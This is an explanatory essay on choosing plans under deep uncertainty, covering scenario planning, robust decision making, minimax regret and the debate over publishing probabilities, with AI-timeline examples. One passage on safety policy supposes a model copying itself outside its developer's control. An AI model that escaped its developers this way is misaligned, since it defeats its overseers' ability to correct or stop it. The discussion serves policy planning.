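Most of the evidence about companies comes from people who practise scenario planning. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a review by a veteran futurist, finds that scenarios influenced companies' decisions when the team that wrote them stayed together to act on what it learned. This is plausible and fits Wack's experience that handing managers a set of scenarios achieves little. But a company that keeps its scenario team together probably also has managers who take planning seriously, and those managers might have made good decisions without the scenarios.

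A controlled study would give similar teams the same decision, have only some of them use scenarios, and compare the results. Researchers would also have to specify which scenario method they were testing, because a result for a two-by-two grid might not apply to the Centre's nine questions or to Wack's long study of oil producers. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another writer's description of the field as "methodological chaos".

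Some of the more direct evidence on scenario planning comes from Tetlock's exercises, and it is discouraging. The stories led people to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. But Tetlock was measuring probability judgements, and scenario planners could fairly reply that they don't ask for any. A manager might misjudge the odds after reading four stories and still choose a better plan because one of the stories exposed a weakness.

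People form their own probabilities even when scenarios come without them. Given three futures that run from slow to fast, readers can easily take the middle one as the forecast. An even number avoids an obvious middle, but people may still choose a favourite. Wack always included a future without surprises because managers who didn't recognise their own view in the set might reject all of it. In his experience, that future rarely came true. Even the planners had favourites. Jefferson recalls that Wack and Newland took an optimistic 1974 scenario seriously, while most of their colleagues saw few or no grounds for it.

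### When no plan wins everywhere

Convergence Analysis says that the ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but that most strategies will work in some and fail in others. It concludes that planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

The ministry's table shows the difficulty. The emergency programme is best in two futures and the university department in the other two. The technical staff are never best, but they have the highest minimum score, 5, so a cautious minister would choose them. They also have the highest average, 5.5, compared with 5.25 for the university department and 5 for the emergency programme. But taking a simple average amounts to assigning each future a probability of 25%.

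Changing those weights can change the answer. Let p be the probability that AI comes early, and suppose that few or many companies are equally likely in either case. The expected scores are then:

- Emergency programme: 2 + 6p
- Technical staff: 5 + p
- University department: 9 − 7.5p

The technical staff have the highest expected score only if p is between about 47% and 60%. The emergency programme is better above that range, and the university department is better below it. A minister who cares only about the worst case can ignore p, but one who wants the best average result needs at least a rough estimate of it.

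## How does robust decision making choose without agreed odds?

Robust decision making (RDM) starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail. The people involved wait until then to ask whether those futures are likely enough to worry about, so they can sometimes agree on a plan while still disagreeing about the odds. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the method in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*.

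Robust decision making grew partly out of an argument at RAND about war simulations. In 1982 a British task force needed about two months to sail to the Falkland Islands. During the voyage, sceptics of combat simulations challenged colleagues who favoured them to predict how the fighting would go. The colleagues declined, saying that their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what use such insight was. The answer from robust decision making is that a model too crude to predict a war might still help a navy choose ships that would cope with many different wars.

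### Finding where a plan fails

Lempert and colleagues describe a cycle of four steps. First, the people with a stake in the decision list their goals, the available plans and what they are unsure about. The ministry in the previous section might aim to have trained inspectors in place before companies deploy AI that can take over AI research. It doesn't know when that will happen, how long hiring will take or whether companies will cooperate.

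Analysts then run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. Each run shows how the plan would do in one possible future, and analysts don't treat any of these futures as the best guess.

In the third step, scenario discovery, analysts look for what the failures have in common. Suppose the ministry's plan fails in 300 of 1,000 simulated futures. An algorithm might find that most of these failures happen when AI arrives within four years and hiring takes more than 18 months. If 320 futures meet both conditions and the plan fails in 240 of them, the conditions have a density of 75% (240 of the 320 futures that meet them) and a coverage of 80% (240 of the 300 failures). Tightening the conditions usually raises the density but lowers the coverage, because fewer of the failures meet them. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked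 Problems*, adds that there should be few enough conditions for people to understand.

Planners in a four-box exercise choose their two axes before testing anything. Scenario discovery derives the axes from the test results, so the ministry would be unlikely to end up with an axis that makes no difference to its plans.

In the fourth step, the participants compare the plans' costs and weaknesses. They, rather than the computer, decide whether to accept a plan or use what they have learned to design a better one and repeat the steps. The ministry might, for instance, arrange to borrow inspectors from other departments if hiring is slow.

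### Regret and acceptable results

Analysts often compare plans by their regret. In any one future,

regret = best payoff available in that future − the plan's payoff

The payoffs in this example are invented. They show how much good each plan would do if AI arrived early, at a middling date or late:

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
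| Slow institution-building | 0 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Mixture | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 |

If AI comes late, the best payoff is 12. Urgent work gets only 2, so its regret is 10. Institution-building has no regret if AI comes late but a regret of 10 if it comes early. The mixture is never more than 4 points behind the best plan, so a ministry would choose it under the minimax regret rule, which picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

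A ministry could instead require an acceptable result in every future. If it requires at least 6 points, only the mixture qualifies. This rule gives the same answer here, but the answer depends on the minimum the ministry chooses. No plan would meet a minimum of 8 in every future, and two of the three would meet a minimum of 2.

The ministry could also choose the plan with the best worst case, which is again the mixture. But under that rule, a single future in which every plan does badly can determine the choice. Suppose that in a fourth future AI arrives next month, and urgent work scores 1 while the other two plans score 0. Urgent work now has the best worst case because of that one point. The largest regrets are still 10, 10 and 4, so the regret rule still picks the mixture. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason to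 prefer regret. For climate policy, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) also finds that the worst-case rule is often too conservative.

Odds can come back in as a range. Suppose everyone gives the middle future a 30% chance but disagrees about e, the probability that AI comes early. The expected payoffs are:

- Urgent work: 2.9 + 8e
- Institution-building: 10.8 − 12e
- Mixture: 7.7 − e

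The mixture has the highest expected payoff if e is between about 28% and 53%, so someone who puts e at 30% and someone who puts it at 50% can choose the same plan while still disagreeing about e. At 63%, the chance Kokotajlo gave in Ord's example for the years before 2033, urgent work has the highest expected payoff. The ministry only has to decide whether e is below 28%, between 28% and 53%, or above 53%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

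### An option nobody chooses

Now suppose a contractor offers the ministry a gamble that would score −1 if AI comes early, 0 at the middling date and 19 if it comes late. The best available payoff in the late future rises from 12 to 19, which increases the other plans' regret there:

| Plan | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 10 | 17 |
| Slow institution-building | 10 | 10 |
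| Mixture | 4 | 11 |
| Gamble | – | 11 |

Institution-building now has the smallest maximum regret. The offer of the gamble has changed the ministry's choice, even though the ministry doesn't take the gamble and its original three plans are unchanged. With the middle future still at 30%, institution-building no longer has the highest expected payoff for any value of e. The gamble beats it when AI is likely to be late, and the mixture or urgent work beats it otherwise.

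Minimax regret violates a property that decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary prove that any plan that is strictly best in at least one future can become the minimax regret choice if somebody adds a suitable extra option. A company could exploit this in a public tender by submitting a bid that it doesn't expect to win. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to help decide which reinforcements to its electricity network to start each year.

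They also prove that combining the regrets differently doesn't solve the problem. Under modest conditions, any regret-based rule that is unaffected by irrelevant options gives the same choices as minimising expected cost with some set of probabilities. A planner who wants to avoid probabilities entirely has to accept that irrelevant options can change the choice, or stop using regret in this form. One partial remedy is to measure each plan against the median option instead of the best one, since one extreme option can't move the median far. In the example, the mixture then comes out best with or without the gamble.

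The rule can also choose a plan that no probabilities would justify. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, three plans have these regrets in three futures:

| Plan | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Plan x has the smallest maximum regret, 4. But tossing a coin between y and z would give average regrets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 in the three futures, each lower than x's. So whatever odds someone gives those futures, either y or z has a lower expected regret than x.

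Departments that use the rule separately may also choose a different plan than they would together. Suppose two identical, unrelated projects each have a regret of 3 in one future if they go ahead, and a regret of 4 in another if they don't. Two departments deciding separately would each go ahead, for a combined regret of up to 6. A single department deciding on both would do only one, which limits its largest regret to 4.

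The minimax regret rule can still be useful. Anderson and Zachary tested it on random problems with three plans and two equally likely futures, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. It gave an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for the worst-case rule. A planner who knew that the futures were equally likely could have reduced the average to 0.325, only 0.004 below what the minimax regret rule achieved without using the odds. In real problems, though, the futures may be far from equally likely.

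The contractor's offer doesn't affect the acceptable-result rule, because the mixture is still the only plan that scores at least 6 in every future. But both rules depend on which futures the planner includes. Institution-building has no regret if the ministry leaves out early AI, while leaving out the middling date doesn't change any plan's largest regret. Anderson and Zachary show that in well-behaved problems, when a planner chooses a single number, such as the share of a budget for urgent work, the answer depends on at most two futures. So a planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities may be relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

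RDM analysts reduce this danger by running thousands of futures instead of three. But the largest regret still tends to come from an extreme future, so they often count the futures in which a plan gives an acceptable result. That count depends on which futures they simulate. If they include twice as many in which AI arrives early, a plan that fails in those futures will look less robust, although nobody has learned anything about when AI will arrive. The count can't be read as a probability unless the sample reflects how likely the futures are.

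### A water plan for southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region of southern California. In 2005, the agency planned to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but the plan didn't account for climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan.

The analysts simulated the plan to 2030 in 200 cases, varying the climate, the cost of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and how well the agency met its own targets. The agency counted a case as a failure if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

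Using scenario discovery, RAND traced the high costs to three of the six uncertainties it considered. Costs were high only when rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, the share of that water soaking into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could therefore concentrate on cases where all three happened together.

RAND then tried other plans:

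| Plan | Cases with high costs (out of 200) |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, fixed for 25 years | About 120 |
| Same first steps, with regular updates | About 30 |
| Chosen plan: updates, more recycling and more storage from wet years | 25 |

Under the updated plans, the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a preset threshold. These reviews and corrections accounted for about 90 of the 95 failures that the chosen plan avoided. Making every improvement immediately would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was harder to carry out. RAND had no good cost data and could only rank the plans by difficulty, so the agency had to judge whether the extra protection was worth the added difficulty.

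Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who were doubtful about climate change supported the result. This is RAND's account of its own work, but it is plausible, because customers didn't have to agree that the region would get drier, only that the agency should check every five years and respond if it did. The simulated benefit assumes that the agency would act on time, and a real agency might have a reason to put off an expensive decision.

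RAND's analysis of terrorism insurance is closer to a dispute about AI, because the most important unknown was what politicians would do. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to continue. RAND ran thousands of combinations of values for 17 uncertain quantities. It found that the cost to taxpayers depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and on how much Congress would pay uninsured owners.

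The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing after a large attack, and almost any other assumption would have reversed their answer. Congress renewed the programme. RAND still used probabilities, starting from an insurance adviser's estimates of future attacks, but it then asked how wrong those estimates would have to be to change the decision.

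### Plans that change along the way

The water agency's updates are a simple form of adaptive planning. In 2013, mostly Dutch researchers published a fuller version, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list possible actions and work out when each would stop being good enough. They then draw a map, like a railway map, showing which actions they could switch to when that happens. They look for a first step that works now and leaves good options open, and they choose what to monitor so that they know when to switch.

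Suppose a riverside town raises its flood wall in 2030, and the new wall is high enough until the river rises another 40 cm. That could happen by 2050 or not until 2090. The town's next option is a barrier that takes 15 years to build. If the river is rising at the faster rate, 2 cm a year, the town must start building when the river has risen 10 cm. At the slower rate, the town could wait until the river has risen 30 cm.

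A town that always starts building at 10 cm will be safe in both futures, but in the slower one it will finish the barrier in 2060, 30 years before the barrier is needed. If the town waits for 30 cm, it may be ten years too late. It could do better by tracking both the river's height and how fast it is rising, but it would still have to decide how much to pay to avoid being late. An adaptive plan postpones part of a decision until there is more evidence, but the planners can still regret when they acted.

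The first step matters because some actions close off others. If the town allows houses on the land behind the wall, it can't later let that land flood. Leaving the land empty would keep that option open, but the town would have fewer homes.

AI leaves much less time for this kind of learning. The water agency planned to check its progress every five years. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double 15 times in five years and become about 33,000 times longer. People planning for AI would need to measure progress more often and have responses they could carry out in months.

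### Has anyone done this for AI?

At least one RDM study examines AI policy, but it is about the economy. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) compared 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The futures differed in how quickly automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on each other. Sytsma measured growth, inequality, regret and how often each package achieved the desired result.

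The model distinguishes between using machines for work that people now do and improving machines at work they already do. All the best-performing packages, whatever the goal, included strong incentives for improving machines at work they already do. Many packages gave moderate growth, but far fewer gave transformative growth, and those depended on more specific assumptions about technology. A government could use the finding about incentives without knowing how fast AI will improve, provided the model describes automation well enough.

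The study doesn't cover what to do if AI might take over AI research in 2027 or in 2045, or if companies might lose control of it. No published study seems to have tested plans for those risks using the whole RDM process. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), is meant for stress-testing policy, but it contains a handful of written scenarios rather than thousands of simulated ones.

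A second RAND model, from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), simulated the American economy from 2025 to 2045 in two kinds of world: one where people use AI only as a tool, and one where AI agents work on their own and can copy themselves. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average, and was about 3.6 times larger by 2045. A steady gap of that size would only roughly double the economy in 20 years, so much of the difference probably comes from simulations in which growth takes off. The median gap in annual growth was smaller, at 2.6 points.

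The comparison assumes that researchers have solved the problems of making the agents safe, so it leaves out the main reason to restrict them. Sytsma does calculate how large the benefits outside the model would need to be to justify giving up agents until 2045. They would need to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much one dislikes risk. A reader can then ask whether avoiding a disaster would be worth that much. This resembles RAND's question about terrorism insurance, but answering it requires at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is.

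Other proposals would apply RDM directly to AI safety. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little planning for what happens when prevention fails. For example, a company may have rules for when to delay a release but no agreed response if a model copies itself outside the company's control and then fails to improve itself further.

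Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each, when and with what resources. The authority running the register would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might have to post a bond that it would lose if it didn't act as promised.

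The register could show that two agencies each expect the other to shut down a data centre. That would be worth knowing, and finding it out doesn't require a forecast. Mengesha expects the register to help people stress-test the plans and model crises that spread from one area to another. But the proposal doesn't include a model for this, and without one it would be hard to tell in which futures the combined response would fail. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. Mengesha points out that a precise commitment limits what managers can do later, and that the company bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

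Some people who work on AI governance want to build the missing simulations. One proposal is for free software that would generate tens of thousands of futures. Policy groups could adapt the software to test their own plans. Another proposal would simulate companies, regulators and the public as separate agents that respond to one another. Both proposals are still outlines. If many groups adopted the same software, a future that it left out could surprise all of them at once.

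### What a usable model would need

Kwa's timeline model is simple enough that computing power isn't an obstacle to testing many plans in many futures. The model has eight parameters, so trying a low, middle and high value for each gives 3⁸, or 6,561, futures. Testing 20 plans in all of them would take about 131,000 runs.

But Kwa's model gives only dates and speeds. To compare plans, the ministry also needs to know how much good 50 trained inspectors would do if AI took over AI research in 2028, and how much more they would do with another two years to prepare. The water analysts could calculate a shortage from rainfall and demand, but nobody has comparable data on how inspections affect the chance of an AI disaster, so this part of the model would be mostly guesses.

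Forecasters also disagree about how AI progress works, and trying many values in one model wouldn't capture that disagreement. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models side by side. In climate research, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates the regret of each candidate policy under 100 different model structures, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. An AI study could likewise test plans in Kwa's model, the AI Futures Model and one in which progress stalls for decades. Each model would need the same added component to estimate what the plans achieve.

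The plans would also change the future they operate in. Anderson and Zachary assume that a decision doesn't affect the scenarios, which is reasonable for a water agency that can't change the rainfall. But a large government programme to speed up AI safety work might lead companies to release models sooner, or persuade another country that a race has begun. A model that leaves out these reactions could recommend a plan that brings about the future the plan was meant to guard against.

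People would also have to agree on what counts as failure, but some care more about growth and others about safety. Lempert tried one way of handling this on an invented town that must decide whether to allow development beside a clean lake. He finds good plans for each of three worldviews, evaluates each plan from the other two, then searches for compromises that all three groups could accept. An AI study could do the same with people who want rapid development and people who want a pause, though there may be no plan that both would accept.

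The first such study would rest on too many guesses for officials to base a national AI policy on it, but it could show which guesses affect the choice. If the ministry's technical staff were worth hiring under nearly every assumption, officials could hire them without agreeing on an arrival date. If the choice depended on whether inspectors take one year or three to train, the ministry could start training a few to see how long it takes.

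## Is it reasonable to withhold probabilities?

A ministry can put off estimating the odds of different AI timelines, but it still has to spend its budget. Defenders of probabilities say that the spending implies some odds anyway, so the ministry should state them and let others check them. Opponents think a number nobody can justify does more harm than no number. Climate scientists began a similar argument in 2001, and the scenarios they argued about never received official odds.

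### What a bet gives away

Suppose a ticket pays £100 if AI can take over AI research before 2033 and nothing if it can't. An official who would pay up to £40 for it treats the event as 40% likely. If the official would also pay £70 for the opposite ticket, a dealer could sell the official both for £110. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the official is certain to lose £10. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s, concluded that people can rule out such losses only if their betting prices obey the rules of probability.

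The official could also turn bets down. No dealer can guarantee a profit from someone who buys the first ticket only below £30 and sells it only above £60. A ministry has less freedom to refuse, because leaving the money unspent is also a choice. In the scenario-planning example, the technical staff had the highest expected score only when p, the chance that AI comes early, was between about 47% and 60%. A minister who hires them seems to be assuming that p is in that range.

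But this holds only if the minister wants the highest expected score, not the best worst case.

The statistician Leonard Savage tried to show that a rational person has to weigh outcomes by their odds. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he listed conditions that sensible choices should meet. For example, people should be able to rank any two plans, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Under another condition, the sure-thing principle, people choosing between two plans should ignore any future in which both give the same result. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if they assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected value.

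The proof doesn't determine what the probabilities should be. Someone who gives HLMI a 1% chance by 2030 and someone who gives it 99% can both satisfy every condition. The axioms therefore give a planner a reason to have some probabilities for timelines, but not to adopt Kokotajlo's or anyone else's. Savage also assumed much of what his critics dispute by requiring people to rank any two plans.

### Known and unknown odds

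The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people can measure some kinds of uncertainty but not others. He called the measurable kind risk. A champagne maker, for example, doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for the other kind, such as that faced by a manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory, who has no such record because no past decision was similar enough. People can still estimate the odds under this kind of uncertainty, and the manufacturer does so, along with forming some sense of how far to trust the estimate. AI timelines are more like the factory decision because, although METR's trend provides a partial record, AI has never taken over its own research before.

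Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, turned the distinction into a test of Savage's conditions in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | £100 | 0 |
| C | £100 | 0 | £100 |
| D | 0 | £100 | £100 |

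Most people prefer A to B, because they know a third of the balls are red. Most also prefer D to C, because they know two-thirds are black or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let b be the probability of black. Preferring A to B implies b is less than 1/3. The probability of yellow is 2/3 − b, so C wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, while D wins with probability 2/3. Preferring D to C therefore implies b is more than 1/3.

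The two choices also break the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D. Without the yellow column, C is the same bet as A and D is the same as B. Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices even after he pointed this out.

None of the ministry's options has known odds, but hiring the technical staff is a bit like betting on red, because its expected score stays between 5 and 6 whatever p is. If p is really 80%, though, hiring the staff scores 5.8, a point less than the emergency programme's 6.8. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black is unknown but must lie between 0 and 2/3, so his example is a better argument for giving a range than for giving nothing.

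### Overconfidence and forecasts that change the outcome

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues warn that experts' probabilities may be inaccurate and lead people to prepare for too few possibilities. Their example is climate sensitivity, or how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. An estimate based on temperatures since 1856 gave a much wider range than the IPCC's official one, which fits the finding that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty. They add that decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their values, and to treat any published distribution as a fact about the future.

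AI forecasters may also be overconfident. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that its developers inferred a few months later. But overconfidence is a reason to widen a distribution, and planners who publish no probabilities can be overconfident too. Leaving a future out of a scenario set has much the same effect as giving it zero probability, and is harder for readers to notice.

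A forecast can also change what it forecasts. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of taking over AI research by 2030 if governments ignore the forecast, but every 10 points in the published figure provoke enough regulation to lower the chance by 4 points. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 36%. A forecaster who knew all this could look for a figure q that remains correct after publication:

q = 60% − 0.4q

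This gives about 43%. In practice, nobody knows how governments will react, and forecasting an early date might attract investors and speed up AI development instead. The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by assuming that no government slows development. The argument that a forecast can change what it predicts is stronger for AI timelines than for rainfall, and it is mainly a reason to state a forecast's assumptions.

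### The climate scenarios that came without odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, developed with six computer models. The team that developed them argued that nobody could say how likely any of the scenarios was.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider disagreed. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that people trying to combat global warming first have to assess how likely it is. He thought politicians should judge what was dangerous or fair, but needed probabilities from experts to do so. Two months later, Grubler and the scenario team's leader, Nakicenovic, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely.

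He co-wrote the 2004 paper and gave fuller reasons. Scientists can check estimates of climate sensitivity against past temperatures, but emissions depend on social, economic and technological forces that influence one another and may behave differently in this century than in the last.

People who needed probabilities supplied their own. That same summer, climate scientists who wanted a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) note in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that users still sometimes do this, or pick a few scenarios and ignore the rest. Equal weights make a future's probability depend on how many versions of it somebody happened to write, so they are less neutral than they seem. If ten of 40 scenarios have high emissions, high emissions get a 25% chance, but adding ten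 more such scenarios would raise that to 40%.

The best-known misreading is of a later scenario, RCP8.5. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, the scenario's creators meant it to be very high, at the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. They stated that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any scenario in its set. Other researchers and the media nevertheless described it as "business as usual", as if the world were heading there without new policies. Carbon Brief attributes this partly to poor communication between energy modellers and climate modellers. The habit was older than RCP8.5. Even Schneider's *The worst-case scenario* had called the highest IPCC scenario of the time business as usual.

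In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They wanted the IPCC to give more attention to scenarios with about 3°C of warming by 2100 and to attach best-estimate probabilities to the full set of scenarios. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) agreed that the IPCC should say that RCP8.5 isn't among the most likely scenarios. But they rejected a single set of probabilities because it could give planners false certainty. Flood defences can take decades to plan and last more than 50 years, so planners also have to consider unlikely amounts of sea-level rise.

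Not everyone thought RCP8.5 was unrealistic. *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) reports that Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy considered it the most suitable scenario for assessing risks up to 2050. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* later found that RCP8.5's successor is unlikely for the second half of the century, which is compatible with their view. A single label such as "worst case" can't convey that a scenario is reasonable for one period and unlikely for another.

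Schneider's side can claim that, as it had predicted, many users without official odds took a scenario from the top of the range as the default. That was probably a worse mistake than experts would have made if asked for probabilities. The other side can answer that it advised users to compare many scenarios, and that people who picked one and called it business as usual ignored that advice. It can add that probabilities published in 2001 might have been badly wrong, and that planners might have trusted them for twenty years.

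AI 2027 did publish probabilities, but many readers still took the year in its title as a prediction, so publishing odds doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. It did make it possible to show that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time of publication, whereas the creators of RCP8.5 could only repeat that they had attached no likelihood to it. The climate case is strong evidence against saying nothing about likelihood, but weaker evidence for giving precise probabilities, because a plain warning that RCP8.5 was an unlikely, high-end case might have been enough.

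### Holding a range

A planner can also hold a range of probabilities. The IPCC does something similar when it describes findings with at least a 66% chance as "likely".

Philosophers often picture the range as a committee whose members each hold a different precise probability, all of them compatible with the evidence. Suppose the members of the ministry's committee put the chance of early AI anywhere from 30% to 70%. The plans then have these expected scores:

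| Plan | p = 30% | p = 50% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Technical staff | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| University department | 6.75 | 5.25 | 3.75 |

Some members think each plan is best, and no plan is better than another according to all of them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) compares several rules for choosing. One permits any plan that at least one member thinks best, so the ministry may choose any of the three. Another permits only plans that every member thinks best, which rules out all three. A more cautious rule judges each plan by the member who expects least from it. This rule selects the technical staff, but members with moderate views have no influence on the result.

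The plans aren't tied, either. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it the better plan. Suppose the ministry improves the emergency programme by half a point in every future. At p = 30% it now scores 4.3, still well below the university department, so the two plans still can't be ranked. Under the permissive rule, the ministry could therefore swap the improved programme for the university department, then swap that for the original programme, and end up half a point worse off in every future.

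A narrow enough range would let the ministry rank its plans. If the whole committee put p between 50% and 55%, every member would choose the technical staff. But published AI timelines differ by far more than that, so a range that reflects their disagreement will often leave the ministry with plans it can't rank.

The philosopher John Broome recommends choosing a best guess and maximising expected value, even when the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. If the ministry's best guess is 62%, the emergency programme has an expected value 0.1 points higher than the technical staff. If 30% would have been a better estimate, the programme's expected value is 1.5 points lower than the staff's. Mogensen and Thorstad think the danger of such a mistake explains much of the appeal of robust methods. Broome could reply that a best guess should already allow for the possibility that 30% is right,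 and that a ministry that took this possibility seriously would have guessed lower than 62%.

### Does a robust plan depend on hidden probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad examine a rule they call robust satisficing, which is to choose the plan that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of futures or probabilities. RAND's analysts tend to recommend this rule, although they have also written that robust decision making (RDM) doesn't determine the best strategy. Mogensen and Thorstad judge the rule by its logic because the method is too new, and the decisions too long-term, to have a track record.

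They compare it with voting. Each possible probability is a voter, and it votes for every plan that it rates as acceptable. An older rule, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in 1966 and which influenced RAND's method, gives each voter one vote for its favourite plan. Applied to the ministry, with p anywhere from 0 to 100% and a score of 5 counting as acceptable, the results are:

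| Plan | Share of voters who think it best | Share who find it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 40% | 50% |
| Technical staff | 13% | 100% |
| University department | 47% | 53% |

Starr's rule chooses the university department, and robust satisficing chooses the technical staff. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer the acceptability vote used in robust satisficing because it handles similar options better. If the ministry split the university department into two slightly different versions, each might get about half of its 47%, and the emergency programme would win under Starr's rule with 40%, while robust satisficing would still choose the technical staff.

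The answer depends on the minimum that counts as acceptable. With a minimum of 6, the university department gets 40% of the votes, the emergency programme 33% and the technical staff almost none.

Mogensen and Thorstad want this minimum to be a fixed level. RAND usually measures success by regret instead, so adding an option can change which plans pass. Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed level makes more sense for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect would make the Earth uninhabitable whatever anyone did, every plan would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. The same would be true of an AI disaster that no available policy could have stopped.

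Their most serious challenge is that the shares in the table treat every value of p as equally important, which looks a lot like giving each value the same probability. Savage had pointed out that assigning probabilities to probabilities produces a single probability. Here it is 50%, the average of all the values from 0 to 100%. A ministry that chose the staff because it refused to assign a probability to early AI may therefore have assumed 50% without noticing.

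One possible defence is that no value of p is correct. The shares would then measure how widely the evidence supports a plan, not the probability of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. RAND's analysts often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests a correct value exists.

The defence of withholding probabilities fails if analysts instead count the futures in which a plan is acceptable, as RDM studies usually do. Suppose a plan is acceptable in k of N simulated futures, so its robustness is k/N. Because exactly one future will happen, k/N is also the plan's expected score if each future has a probability of 1/N and the plan earns 1 point for an acceptable result and 0 otherwise. Ranking plans by robustness is therefore the same as ranking them by expected score with every future equally likely.

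The challenge applies to the final ranking of plans, but much of RDM takes place before plans are ranked. Lempert and colleagues accept that choosing the models and their inputs takes judgement, and that their approach is in many ways more subjective than forecasting. They use a few probabilities, but only at the end, to show how likely the remaining dangers would have to be to justify abandoning a plan.

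*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates this with a simplified study of Boston's water supply. Engineers wanted the reservoirs to meet demand with 95% reliability, and worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make them miss that target. Climate scientists then had to judge the chances of only two futures, "too dry" and "wet enough", instead of giving a full forecast. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both a slight shortage and a severe one.

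A ministry could similarly ask forecasters only whether AI will take over AI research before its inspectors are ready. The forecasters might agree more closely on that than on a whole curve, but the ministry couldn't tell from their answer whether the inspectors would be a month or five years late.

### Extinction risk and arrival dates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to disregard estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that nobody can justify such an estimate. Insurers predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters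 can only guess.

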